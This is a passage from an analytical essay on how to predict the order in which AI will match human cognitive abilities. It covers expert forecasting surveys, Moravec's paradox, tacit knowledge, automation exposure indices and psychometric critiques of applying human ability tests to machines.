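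In the second round, experts rated recognising known patterns and understanding language near the top, and social and emotional abilities at the bottom. Kalamova doubts that this order is reliable. The project next planned to use O\*NET's everyday examples of ability levels, so that experts would have the same levels in mind.

OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the second round. In follow-up meetings, the experts said it had closed some of the gaps they had described in language and reasoning, but they still saw problems with complex instructions and with producing anything reliably new. Their ratings described the technology of mid-2022 and were out of date almost immediately.

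### Asking researchers for dates

In other surveys, experts estimate when machines will be able to do something, so their answers can be checked later. Katja Grace and her co-workers ran the largest series of these surveys, questioning AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the last two rounds. The October 2023 round had 2,778 participants, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

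The survey covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Each respondent made three estimates for each of four tasks, such as a 10% chance that AI could do the task within three years, 50% within eight and 90% within twenty. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three estimates and averaged the curves for each task. The forecast date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

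A task counted as "feasible" once one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, even if none chose to. A demonstration therefore proves that a task has become feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that no laboratory has tried.

Respondents in 2023 thought AI had at least an even chance of being able to do each of the 39 tasks within ten years, with six exceptions. These included wiring a house, writing a machine-learning paper, proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each.

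Experts' forecasts depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and asked the rest how probable it was by a given year. The first group gave even odds that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 17 years, and the second group within 34. Combining both groups' answers puts even odds at 2047. When asked about the automation of every occupation, which ought to mean nearly the same thing, respondents gave a date of 2116.

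The order of the tasks should be more reliable than the dates, because Grace and colleagues assigned the question wording at random and the wording would shift the dates for every task in the same direction. But few of the 39 tasks resemble a test of the abilities that lead the OECD ranking. The closest are recognising an object after seeing it once, which needs memory, and learning to sort long lists, which is a form of information ordering. Spreadsheets can already sort lists, but the researchers were forecasting when a program would learn to do it by itself, so even this forecast would not show when machines matched people at putting things in order.

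A newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in the panel's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. Such wide disagreement among specialists on a question with a clear answer is a reason not to rely on any average.

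The panel's organisers first reported a 23% probability for a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. The survey had actually asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick that scenario as the closest to reality. The organisers corrected the report after critics pointed out the error.

### How the dates turned out

Several of the forecast milestones can now be compared with what happened. In the table, the forecast dates for translation and essays come from the 2016 survey round, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the rest come from the 2023 round. Each task draws mainly on one ability or skill, though none tests only that.

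| Task | Mainly needs | Even odds expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating text | Written comprehension | 2024 | ChatGPT could translate by late 2022 |
| High-school essay | Written expression | 2026 | ChatGPT passed law and business exams by early 2023 |
| Coding a payment website | Programming | By 2028 | AI wrote most of the code at leading laboratories by 2026 |
| Publishable theorems | Mathematical reasoning | After 2033 | An OpenAI model settled an 80-year-old conjecture in May 2026 |
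| Millennium Prize problem | Mathematical reasoning | After 2033 | The Riemann hypothesis fell to a proof made with AI in November 2026 |

The evidence is weakest for translation, because the survey's standard was matching a fluent amateur, which takes more than being able to translate. The evidence for the essay is stronger. For the payment website, the evidence is indirect but hard to doubt, because the code that AI now writes at these companies is more demanding than an online checkout.

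The forecasts were furthest out in mathematics. In May, a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart was disproved. The news site The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the disproof. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Even the more confident experts in 2025 had been thinking about 2040.

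One early result doesn't refute a forecast that gives even odds of an event happening by a certain date, since half of such events should happen before then. Five early results out of five are stronger evidence against the forecasts, but I chose tasks whose outcomes are known, which favours early results because it leaves out tasks that are running late.

Grace and colleagues found that by 2023, forecasts had moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks they had included since 2016. Part of this shift may be an artefact, because they kept tasks in the survey even if machines had already done them, and the fitted curves start at the date of the survey. A task that became feasible in 2021 could therefore only get a date after 2023, which looks like a delay.

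That explanation doesn't work for truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon, which were far from automated in 2023 and whose expected dates had also moved later since 2016. The date for AI researcher moved earlier. Driving and surgery depend on perceiving and handling things in the physical world, and selling depends on dealing with people, so the researchers' views had moved closer to Frey and Osborne's on two of their bottlenecks. Originality, the cognitive ability on that list, is harder to judge. Respondents in 2016 expected a machine-written bestseller in 2049, while those in 2023 expected one by the mid-2030s at the latest.

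## The view that evolution, data and checkable answers set the order

Some researchers try to predict the order in which AI will match human abilities from what makes each ability easy or hard to reproduce in a machine, rather than from expert surveys, which record opinions that date quickly. They have proposed four main causes: how long evolution has worked on an ability, how much digital data there is to learn it from, how much of it people can put into words, and whether a computer can check the results.

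Of the three causes, evolution conflicts most with the OECD ranking. It implies that mathematics will be among the first abilities machines match and perception among the last, but the ranking places speed of closure, a perceptual ability, fourth and mathematical reasoning fifteenth.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old child. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox.

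Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used the observation to set out the order in which computers would match human abilities. He compared the abilities to a landscape and computers' progress to a slowly rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are the lowlands, which began to flood in the middle of the twentieth century. Theorem proving and chess are the foothills, which the water was just reaching when he wrote. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks, which he expected the water to cover within another fifty years.

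His explanation is evolutionary, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection improves an ability slowly, over a great many generations.
2. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so selection has had time to make people extremely good at both.
3. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are still bad at it.
4. How hard it is to build a machine that matches people at something depends on how good people really are at it, whatever it feels like to do.
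5. Machines should therefore overtake people first at recent abilities, such as mathematics, and last at old ones, such as perception and movement.

On this view, seeing feels effortless because the brain is so well equipped for it, while long division feels hard because the brain has no equipment for it and people have to improvise.

Moravec also tried to estimate the size of the difference. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to match it. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. When the same brain does arithmetic, he estimated, it manages less than one instruction a second.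 A computer therefore has to be far more powerful to match a person's eyesight than to beat a person at arithmetic, which even a very modest computer can do.

Computing power alone turned out to be a poor guide to when AI would match humans in flexibility of closure. Moravec thought that a similar ability, finding three-dimensional objects in clutter, would take about ten billion instructions a second. At the yearly doubling he reported, ordinary AI programs would have had that much power by about 2003. The experts the OECD consulted in 2022 still thought picking objects out of clutter was hard for robots, although picking also requires dexterity.

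Moravec's later essay *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) argued that office work is tiring because a clerk has to attend to a few symbols while ignoring nearly all the kinds of signals that kept human ancestors alive, such as noises down the hall and the smell of the ink. A calculating machine has no such distractions to ignore. The work is also unforgiving, because one missed digit may ruin the whole calculation, whereas a gatherer who drops a berry loses very little. The same reasoning fits the standard tests of memorisation and perceptual speed, which use arbitrary word pairs and rows of digits.

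### Differences between people as a clue

Nobody can look up how old an ability is, so the evolutionary argument needs an indirect sign of how much selection has improved it. Erdil (2024) proposed one in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI.

Erdil thinks the age of an ability explains too little on its own. Basic communication is very old, for example, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. For selection to have improved an ability much, the ability must also have made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Being good at communicating is of little use to an animal when the rest of its species is bad at it, so selection did little to improve communication until human culture began to develop.

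Erdil also works out what evolution could have improved. He puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes and the information in the brain's connections at about 100 terabytes, 250,000 times as much. Genes therefore can't specify each connection, only the brain's general design and the way it learns, and each person has to learn the rest. Current AI systems use at least as much computation as a brain and far more data. If the brain learned no more efficiently than they do, they would already outperform people at everything. Because they don't, Erdil infers that the brain has better algorithms for some abilities, most likely the old and vital ones.

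Natural selection tends to remove poor versions of vital traits, so people differ little in them. Nobody expects one person's metabolism to be ten times as efficient as another's for genetic reasons, but Erdil thinks one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. A wide gap therefore suggests that selection has done little to improve an ability and that human performance is far from the best possible. Erdil's rule is that AI should automate a task sooner when the best people are further ahead of the median person after equal training. Without equal training, the gap might only reflect differences in practice.

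The rule also explains why the paradox is surprising. People judge how hard something is by how far the best performers outdo everybody else, so chess looks harder than language, and language harder than controlling one's muscles. Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse.

In December 2024 Erdil used this reasoning to forecast which work AI would automate relatively early:

- the abstract parts of mathematics and science
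- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels and music
- much of the senior management work that people can do remotely

Erdil expected AI to make managers more productive but not replace them, partly for legal and social reasons. AI would take on the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later.

The rule is hard to apply to the abilities in O\*NET. Factor analysis finds only abilities in which people differ, so it would miss any ability that everyone had equally. Test scores also usually show only how someone ranks against others. Such a score can place a person in the top tenth for memory, but it can't show that they remember ten times as much as the median person, which is the kind of figure Erdil needs. A wide gap can also have causes besides weak selection, such as luck, which may give two share traders of nearly equal skill very different returns.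 Erdil calls variation one signal among many and admits that it doesn't always work well.

### What people cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot explain, such as how to stay upright on a bicycle. Autor (2014) argued in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* that tacit knowledge had shaped fifty years of computerisation.

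A programmer has to know the steps of a task to write a conventional program for it. The economist Autor concluded that computers would take over tasks with explicit rules and leave the others to people. Nobody can fully state the rules for breaking an egg on the rim of a bowl or for recognising a species of bird from a glimpse. Recognising the bird is a fair example of speed of closure.

Autor says people can write out complete rules for calculation and for storing, sorting and retrieving structured information. These tasks cover much of what information ordering and memorisation contribute to office work, and his explanation doesn't rely on evolution. He prefers Polanyi's paradox to Moravec's because Polanyi's also explains why formal reasoning is easy for computers. People invented arithmetic and logic as explicit procedures, so the instructions already existed when computers arrived.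 Eyesight wasn't invented by people, so engineers have to reverse-engineer it.

He also quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who warned in 1965 that machines threatened the office worker's "sorting, filing, checking, calculating, remembering, comparing, okaying skills". Sorting, remembering and comparing closely match information ordering, memorisation and perceptual speed, the top three abilities in the OECD ranking. Heilbroner wrote this 45 years before the period the ranking covers, which strengthens the suspicion that the top of the ranking reflects what computers in general are good at.

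Machine learning has weakened Polanyi's barrier because people no longer have to state the rules. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) called AI's strengths the inverse of the conventional computer's, writing that AI acquires tacit knowledge remarkably well but "is not trustworthy with facts and numbers". The remark about numbers is out of date now that AI is settling famous conjectures in mathematics.

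If a machine can learn what nobody can explain, it still needs enough examples. People have left a huge written record of how they use language, but hardly any record of what a plumber's fingers feel when a thread begins to slip. The second half of Erdil's argument is that AI systems can compensate for poorer algorithms by training on far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime, so automation should come early where examples are plentiful.

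### Schaal's index of four factors

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned these ideas into scores for more than 19,000 O\*NET tasks. Three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rated each task from 0 (hardest to automate) to 2 (easiest) on four factors: variation between workers with the same training, abundance of digital data, tacit knowledge, and the advantage that the brain's design gives people, which Schaal calls the algorithmic efficiency gap. High tacit knowledge and a large brain advantage both score 0. The instructions to the models included these examples.

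| Factor | Example of a 0 | Example of a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between workers | Routine blood draws | Developing trading strategies |
| Digital data | Adjusting machinery by feel and sound | Debugging software |
| Tacit knowledge | Inspecting a venue for an event | Typing paper forms into a spreadsheet |
| Brain's advantage | Repairing plumbing | Writing software documentation |

A task's score is the plain average of its four ratings, so ratings of 2, 2, 0 and 1 give 1.25. Schaal then averaged the three models' results and combined the task scores for each occupation, counting core tasks twice.

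Management, science and technical occupations were the most exposed groups, and maintenance, agriculture and construction were the least. Among single occupations, online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers scored near the top, while riggers and power-line installers scored near the bottom. Pharmacy technicians were in the top five, which was probably a mistake. Google's model, the smallest of the three, gave high scores to almost any job with "technician" in its title. It also returned usable ratings for only about 60% of the tasks. The other two models agreed well, with a correlation of 0.81.

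Schaal tests the theory mainly by comparing these results with Erdil's forecasts, which they fit. Management, science and technical work lead the list, and graphic designers stand in for art without physical skill. But the models' instructions stated that wide variation suggests weak optimisation by evolution and may make a task easier to automate. An index that adds up the factors a theory names will tend to agree with the theory, whether or not the theory is true. Schaal concedes a narrower problem, that the software examples may have pushed software jobs up the list, but replies that these jobs are not among the very highest. The agreement between the three models is similarly limited as evidence, because they all followed the same instructions. Testing the theory properly requires evidence from outside the index, and Schaal offers mainly correlations with earlier indices.

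The most useful finding may be that tacit knowledge conflicts with the other three factors. Work at which people differ widely, and which leaves plenty of data, tends to take years of experience. Suppose that trading strategies score 2 for variation and 0 for tacit knowledge, and that typing in forms scores 0 and 2. Both tasks get a total of two points from these factors, so the average treats them alike. Machines would master trading first under Erdil's rule and typing first under Polanyi's paradox. The index resolves this disagreement by convention, giving all four factors equal weight.

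### Answers that a computer can check

Schaal's factors leave out whether answers can be checked, which has become more important as training methods have changed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and a checker scores each attempt. Training then makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats. The method needs problems and a reliable checker, but no examples of good answers. A model trained this way can therefore become better than the people whose writing it first learned from.

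Chess suits the method because every game ends with a result. Much of mathematics suits it too, because a program can compare a numerical answer with the correct one or check a formal proof line by line. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives law as a contrasting case in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. A model could write millions of legal arguments, but there is no quick and accurate way to tell which ones are good.

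Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, scored 17,951 O\*NET tasks for how well they suit reinforcement learning. A language model first decided whether a task needs a body. About 41% of the tasks do, and these scored zero. The model rated each of the others from 1 to 10 on eight properties:

- how firmly someone can verify the result
- whether a computer can simulate the setting cheaply
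- whether the relevant information is visible
- how little the task varies from one occasion to the next
- how short the chain of decisions is
- how quick and detailed the feedback is
- whether software can operate the necessary tools
- whether the work leaves a product that can be graded

The index rescales the average rating to run from 0 to 100:

index = (average rating − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

A task that averages 7 therefore scores about 67. The same task can score differently in different jobs. Drafting a letter is routine for a legal secretary, but a chief executive's letter may commit the company to something.

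Data entry keyers scored highest at 71, followed by correspondence clerks and proofreaders at just under 69. Much of a proofreader's work is comparing characters quickly and accurately, so this supports the view that AI will match perceptual speed early, at least on a screen. Graders and sorters of farm produce also compare things, but they scored zero because of the physical test, since they handle what they compare. The index does not measure whether a camera could do the comparing.

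The index has a correlation of 0.88 with a well-known measure of exposure to language models, but the correlation fell to 0.15 when Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink left out the physical tasks. So the two measures agree on which work software cannot do, but they order the remaining work in largely unrelated ways. The checks on the OECD ranking had the same weakness.

Chief executives, musicians and microbiologists score high for exposure to language models but low for exposure to reinforcement learning, because the results of their work are slow to appear or a matter of taste. Railway conductors and gas plant operators show the opposite pattern, because they work with little text but their instruments quickly show whether they acted correctly.

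These scores are still one language model's opinions. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say the scores have yet to be compared with human experts' ratings and with actual automation. A single underlying factor accounts for 65% of the variation in the eight ratings, so the model may have formed one general impression of each task instead of eight separate judgements.

### The causes applied to five abilities

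None of these authors scored the O\*NET abilities individually, but their reasoning can be applied to each one. In the table, "early" means that the cause gives reason to expect machines to match people relatively soon. Social judgement here means reading other people and deciding how to treat them.

| Ability | Evolution | Digital data | Explicit rules | Checkable answers | Do the causes agree? |
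|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Early for lists, late for places and events | Early | Early | Early | Mostly |
| Closure | Late | Early | Late | Early | No |
| Perceptual speed | Early for symbols, late for objects | Early | Early for symbols, late for objects | Early | Only for symbols |
| Mathematical reasoning | Early | Mixed | Mixed | Early | Mostly |
| Social judgement | Late | Mixed | Late | Late | Mostly |

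The causes conflict most over closure, the ability to recognize something partly hidden. Closure is an ancient ability that people once needed to spot prey and predators in the undergrowth, and nobody can explain how they do it, which points to a late match. But anyone can make a closure puzzle by covering parts of an ordinary photograph, and whoever covered it knows what is underneath. Training examples are therefore easy to make and a computer can check every answer, which points to an early match. Whether machines match people early at closure is thus a good test of which causes matter more.

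How soon AI matches human perceptual speed depends largely on the material being compared. A simple program can perfectly compare two part numbers, which is a recent, rule-bound activity, while comparing two pieces of fruit for ripeness draws on much older abilities.

Mathematical reasoning gets two mixed entries because calculation is easier than research. Research depends on hunches about where to look for a proof, which lack the explicit rules used to check one. Erdil thinks the only real obstacle to automating research is a shortage of good data, and expects paid experts and computer-generated examples to overcome it.

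The evolutionary theory and Erdil's rule for applying it can lead to different predictions about social judgement. Moravec places social interaction among the abilities machines will match last, because humans have long lived in groups and getting along with others has always mattered. But people differ widely in how well they manage others, and under Erdil's rule that is a reason to expect early automation. Erdil avoids the contradiction by treating the management of large organisations as a new skill at which people are particularly bad. This explanation is reasonable for running a multinational company, but less so for calming an angry customer.

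Together, the causes support ranking memorisation high, as the OECD does, and also perceptual speed when it is applied to symbols. They do not clearly support the OECD's high rankings for the two closure abilities, and they suggest that mathematical reasoning should rank well above fifteenth.

### Objections and replies

Computers were good at arithmetic and recall from the start. Engineers achieved this without studying evolution, by building machines to store numbers and follow rules. Memory in general is very old, because an animal that moves about has to remember where it found food and danger. A simple reading of the evolutionary argument would therefore place memory late in the order. Its defenders can point to Moravec's clerk and reply that holding strings of arbitrary symbols is a recent demand that people meet badly. This reply is convincing, but it only explains why people score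 low. Polanyi's paradox better explains why machines scored high.

Another difficulty is that machines learned to recognise images before they learned to converse. Eyesight is hundreds of millions of years older than language, so if age alone set the order, fluent conversation should have come first. Narayanan dates the breakthrough in computer vision to about 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. He adds that vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until that breakthrough, when people stopped citing it. Most of the ideas behind deep learning existed before 1988, but researchers only began to run AI on graphics chips shortly before the breakthrough, so the delay was largely due to hardware.

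Erdil compares chatbots with autonomous robots instead, and in that case AI did acquire the more recently evolved ability first. One could also say that naming the object in a clear photograph is a small part of what a one-year-old's vision does, or that labelled photographs were unusually plentiful. These replies are fair, but the last one explains the order by data, and if data can reverse the order that evolution predicts, evolution alone is not enough to predict it.

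Narayanan mainly objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it may be an illusion created by the choice of tasks. In a set of 100 tasks, 25 might be easy for both people and AI, 25 hard for both, 25 easy only for people, and 25 easy only for AI. Knowing that a task in this set is easy for people would not help predict whether it is easy for AI. But researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of a picture, because these are dull. They also rarely discuss tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs, because they make no progress on them. Among the 50 tasks that remain, every task that is easy for people is hard for AI, so the paradox seems to hold perfectly even though the full set shows no relationship.

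The essay *Moravec's Paradox comes from the availability heuristic* reaches a similar conclusion, that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are uncorrelated rather than inversely related. Erdil disagrees. He thinks that brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, so tasks that are hard for one should tend to be hard for the other, and that this similarity is hidden because natural selection favored some abilities much more than others. The example of the 100 tasks shows how the illusion of an inverse relationship could arise, but not that it did arise this way. Testing this would require measuring how people and machines perform on tasks drawn at random from a list such as O\*NET's.

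Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate, recent skill that machines can acquire without the older skills it builds on. Reasoning programs of the 1970s worked in closed settings such as block-stacking and failed outside them. When he wrote, he considered reasoning still unsolved in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research. AI's mathematical results since then weaken his general claim but fit his alternative explanation rather well, because mathematics is the research field where a computer can most easily check the answers.

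The remaining worry is that Moravec was explaining in 1988 what had already happened, and an explanation fitted to the past may fail on the future. His forecasts have a mixed record. The order in his 1998 landscape has held up so far, since machines have matched humans at chess and theorem proving while plumbing is still a human trade. But in 2000 he expected robots to progress through minds like those of a lizard, a mammal and a small primate before they reached humanlike reasoning. Language models began doing research mathematics without passing through any of these stages. He was right, though, to doubt that hand-written reasoning programs would ever acquire common sense.

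In Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil defends reasoning from first principles by pointing out that forecasters who extrapolated from the technology of their day, such as Frey and Osborne, went wrong when the technology changed. Erdil's own forecasts about mathematics and software have done well. But language models could already write code and solve textbook problems in December 2024, so extrapolation would have led to similar forecasts. The argument from checkable answers also predicts success in both fields, so these cases can't show which cause was responsible.

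Comparing senior management with plant control would be more informative. Under Erdil's rule, AI should match much of senior management early, because the best managers are so far ahead of typical ones. Under the reinforcement-learning index, AI should learn a gas plant operator's work more readily than a chief executive's, because the operator's instruments show within minutes whether a decision was right, while a chief executive may wait years to find out.

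## The view that lists of human abilities do not fit machines

Gig workers, AI experts and evolutionary theorists disagree about which abilities machines will match first, but they all assume that machines, like people, can have abilities such as memorisation or closure to varying degrees. Several psychologists and computer scientists doubt this. Psychologists infer abilities from correlations among people's test scores, and machines' scores may not fall into the same groups. If they don't, the question of which ability comes first may have no clear answer, because machines may match different parts of an ability at different times.

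*Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, by the computer scientist Hernández-Orallo, explains that a list of human abilities may combine two essentially different processes because people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, or separate two similar processes because different genes or parts of the brain handle them. Chess and go, for instance, look like the same kind of game to a person. Computers reached superhuman level at chess in the late 1990s, but took about 20 more years to match people at go, using a completely different approach. A forecast that treated board games as a single ability would therefore need two dates for it.

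### Measurement invariance

In a digit-span test, a person hears a string of digits and repeats it. People who can repeat longer strings also tend to reason better, so the score helps predict how well a person reasons. It doesn't predict reasoning in a tape recorder, which can repeat a very long string but can't reason.

Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply it to AI using a standard model of a test score:

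score = *α* + *λ* × *ξ* + *ε*

Here *ξ* is the test-taker's true level of the ability, *λ* is the number of points each extra unit of ability adds, *α* is the expected score at an ability of zero, and *ε* is noise. A test is invariant if test-takers with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. A weaker form of invariance requires only that *λ* be the same in both groups.

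Suppose *α* is 2 and *λ* is 1 for people, so that someone with an ability of 5 repeats seven digits on average. A recorder with half an hour of tape can repeat 1,800 digits at one per second. The human equation would give it an ability of 1,798, which would imply that it reasons better than any person in history. But its score depends only on the length of the tape, so the equation doesn't apply to it.

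The example is a little unfair to psychologists, because Kyllonen notes that repeating digits backwards seems to need a different ability from repeating them in the order heard. Repeating them backwards requires storing and rearranging the digits at the same time, so it is more like a test of working memory, which correlates highly with reasoning. But the objection still holds, because a very short program that can't reason can reverse a list of any length.

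Language models are much more like people than tape recorders are, so researchers have to check whether invariance holds for them. Some have checked with personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which three models took a standard questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers didn't form the five groups that human answers form. A common measure of the test's internal consistency could still be acceptable despite these problems.

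A program can match the human average on such a questionnaire without reading it. Many questionnaires use a scale from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring of some statements, so that a 4 counts as a 2. If half the statements are scored this way, a program that always answers 4 gets an average of 3. Sühr and colleagues cite a human sample whose averages on five traits ran from 2.89 to 3.66.

Personality questionnaires have no right answers, so these failures don't prove that tests of cognitive abilities fail too. A program can't solve a hard reasoning problem by agreeing with everything. But Sühr and colleagues argue that anyone who treats a machine's score as a measure of a human trait must first show that the test works for machines. They compare skipping this step to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm and concluding from a reading of zero that the robot is dead.

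Checking whether a list of human abilities fits machines is hard because factor analysis needs a population of test-takers. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that researchers haven't settled whether a language model is an individual or a population. They could treat a few hundred models as the population, but many models are closely related, so the correlations might depend heavily on which ones the researchers included.

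### Why some early matches would mean little

Kyllonen, advising the OECD on which human tests might be useful for measuring AI, suggested leaving out memory. Psychologists' memory tests use arbitrary material, and researchers have not shown that the ability these tests measure has its own link to success in education, as they have for reasoning and acquired knowledge. Working memory overlaps so much with reasoning that a separate test might add little. Technology has also reduced the need for people to memorise arbitrary strings of words and symbols.

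Kyllonen is equally doubtful about processing speed. A typical test is an easy vocabulary or reasoning test, such as judging whether two common words mean the same thing, and the score is the time taken. He finds it difficult to imagine how anyone could learn much about AI from such tasks. If a machine can certainly answer the question, timing it mostly measures the speed of its hardware.

On this argument, an early "match" in memory or speed means almost nothing if it is based on a test of this kind. For example, perfect recall of a list of word pairs shows only that a computer's disk works.

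However, Kyllonen's argument is about tests, and he calls memory and learning "obviously important human abilities". A receptionist who recognises a patient's voice and remembers last month's complaint is using memory in a way the word-pair test doesn't measure. Kyllonen also treats perceptual speed, along with flexibility of closure, mainly as part of visual perception, which he doesn't propose dropping. His objection therefore applies well to comparing rows of clean digits, but much less to comparing worn machine parts in poor light or finding a shape in a tangle of lines.

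### Three ways a score can mislead

Kyllonen recommends that people who test machines borrow three warnings from human testing. One concerns construct-irrelevant variance, or differences in scores caused by something the test isn't supposed to measure. A mathematics question with a diagram, for example, partly tests eyesight. Sühr and colleagues note that the order of the answers in a multiple-choice test can affect an AI's score. If a model picks Canberra as the capital of Australia when it is option A but not when it is option D, its score partly reflects the layout of the test.

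Teaching to the test raises a score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. Hernández-Orallo reports that whenever a set of IQ problems became available to AI researchers, they built systems that excelled at it, in less and less time, but those systems could do nothing else. The Winograd Schema Challenge had a similar problem. It asked programs what "it" referred to in sentences such as "The wardrobe wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide". Replacing "wide" with "narrow" changes the answer, so the questions seemed to require common sense, but several systems did very well by exploiting statistical patterns in the wording. People also train for tests, but Hernández-Orallo thinks they do so less.

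A test may also cover only part of an ability, a problem psychologists call construct underrepresentation. A vocabulary test, for instance, leaves out most of what people do with language. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they drew their questions mainly from text-based tests, so perception in images and sound, long-range planning and tool use are underrepresented. A model could do well on the questions they classed as requiring perception and still be unable to find a screwdriver in a photograph of a workbench.

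### Tests of potential and tests of skill

The psychologist Ackerman, in *Abilities and skills*, calls ability testing "fundamentally mismatched" with the question of whether AI can replace people, because of what the tests are for. In the early 1900s the French psychologist Alfred Binet wanted to predict which children would fail at school, and his successors have mostly tried to predict who will do well in education or training. An intelligence test doesn't show whether someone can already mend a pipe or treat a patient.

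Ackerman borrows Aristotle's distinction between potentiality and actuality, illustrated by a block of bronze and the statue it could become. A processor and a six-jointed robot arm have enormous potential to do human work, but they can do none of it without the right software. A high ability score means that training a person will probably succeed, but Ackerman considers a machine's potential practically useless for determining what it can do today.

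He would test knowledge and skills directly, with the exams that license people for a trade. Candidates for a barber's licence in New York, for example, have to taper the hair at the nape and trim the sideburns. The test has to include a practical demonstration, because someone might write out a Beethoven sonata from memory without being able to play it.

Ackerman acknowledges that licensing examinations also have weaknesses. Most show only whether a candidate reaches a minimum standard, so they can't rank those who pass. They also don't test skills that nearly every adult has. People need little training to sort mail because most can already read handwriting, but reading handwritten addresses was a major challenge for early AI. A machine could therefore pass the specialised parts of an examination but fail at something the examiners never thought to include.

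### Which people, and with which tools

Hernández-Orallo warns that the average person is a misleading threshold for "human-level" performance. The choice of threshold can reverse the order in which machines match two abilities. Suppose the average person scores 50 on a memory test and the best person scores 60, while on an arithmetic test the average person scores 40 and the best scores 90. A program that starts at zero on both tests and gains ten points a year would match the average person at arithmetic after four years and at memory after five. But it would match the best person at memory after six years and at arithmetic only after nine.

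Tools complicate the comparison further. Ackerman describes how people first made tools that extended their muscles, such as levers, then tools for the senses, such as telescopes, and finally tools for thinking, such as calculators. Ability tests have usually banned most tools, although many jobs are impossible without them. Testing dentists without X-ray machines would show how well they manage without X-rays, which matters little to patients. Ackerman sees no easy way to decide which tools a person and a machine should each have in a fair comparison.

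AI can itself be such a tool. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes between handing a whole task to a machine and using what he calls an AI extender. A driver with a navigation app still drives through the city and decides which way to go, but has a better sense of direction than any driver has alone. People also remember fewer facts when they can look them up, which some call the Google effect. He regards this as a gain as long as the technology works, and thinks people should take tests with the tools they normally use.

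If he is right, better machine memory also raises the human score that machines have to beat. A doctor with a searchable database can find more facts than one without, so a machine that overtakes unaided human memory may not overtake a doctor with a database. Machines benefit from tools too. Prunty and colleagues tested models without added tools, but point out that companies increasingly add tools such as external memory and planning software, which can make up for a model's weaknesses.

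### Abilities as a link between jobs and AI research

Despite his warnings, Kyllonen concludes that a framework of abilities is likely to be useful for evaluating machines. Hernández-Orallo also wants to evaluate AI by its abilities, because success at one task is a poor guide to what else a system can do. But he objects to using human tests and lists of abilities unchanged.

*Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) uses abilities as a middle layer between AI benchmarks and work tasks. Hardly any job involves playing go, so comparing benchmarks directly with job descriptions would leave out a go-playing program. But go requires planning and learning, which many jobs also require. Tolan and colleagues therefore linked 59 work tasks to 14 abilities, and the same abilities to 328 benchmarks.

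Their list draws on research into people, animals and AI. They listed two abilities separately if a person, animal or machine could conceivably master one and fail at the other. This partly answers the objection about correlations, because the list no longer depends only on which abilities correlate in people. They left out processing speed, which they don't consider a proper ability.

Six annotators from several disciplines marked which abilities each task absolutely required, discussed the results and then repeated the exercise. An ability counted as required if at least two of the annotators had marked it. The table gives some of the results.

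| Task | Abilities it requires |
|---|---|
| Writing letters or emails | Comprehension and expression, communication |
| Calculating prices or budgets | Quantitative and logical reasoning |
| Carrying heavy loads | Sensorimotor interaction, attention and search, navigation |
| Teaching or training people | Memory, comprehension and expression, communication, understanding other minds |
| Standing | None |

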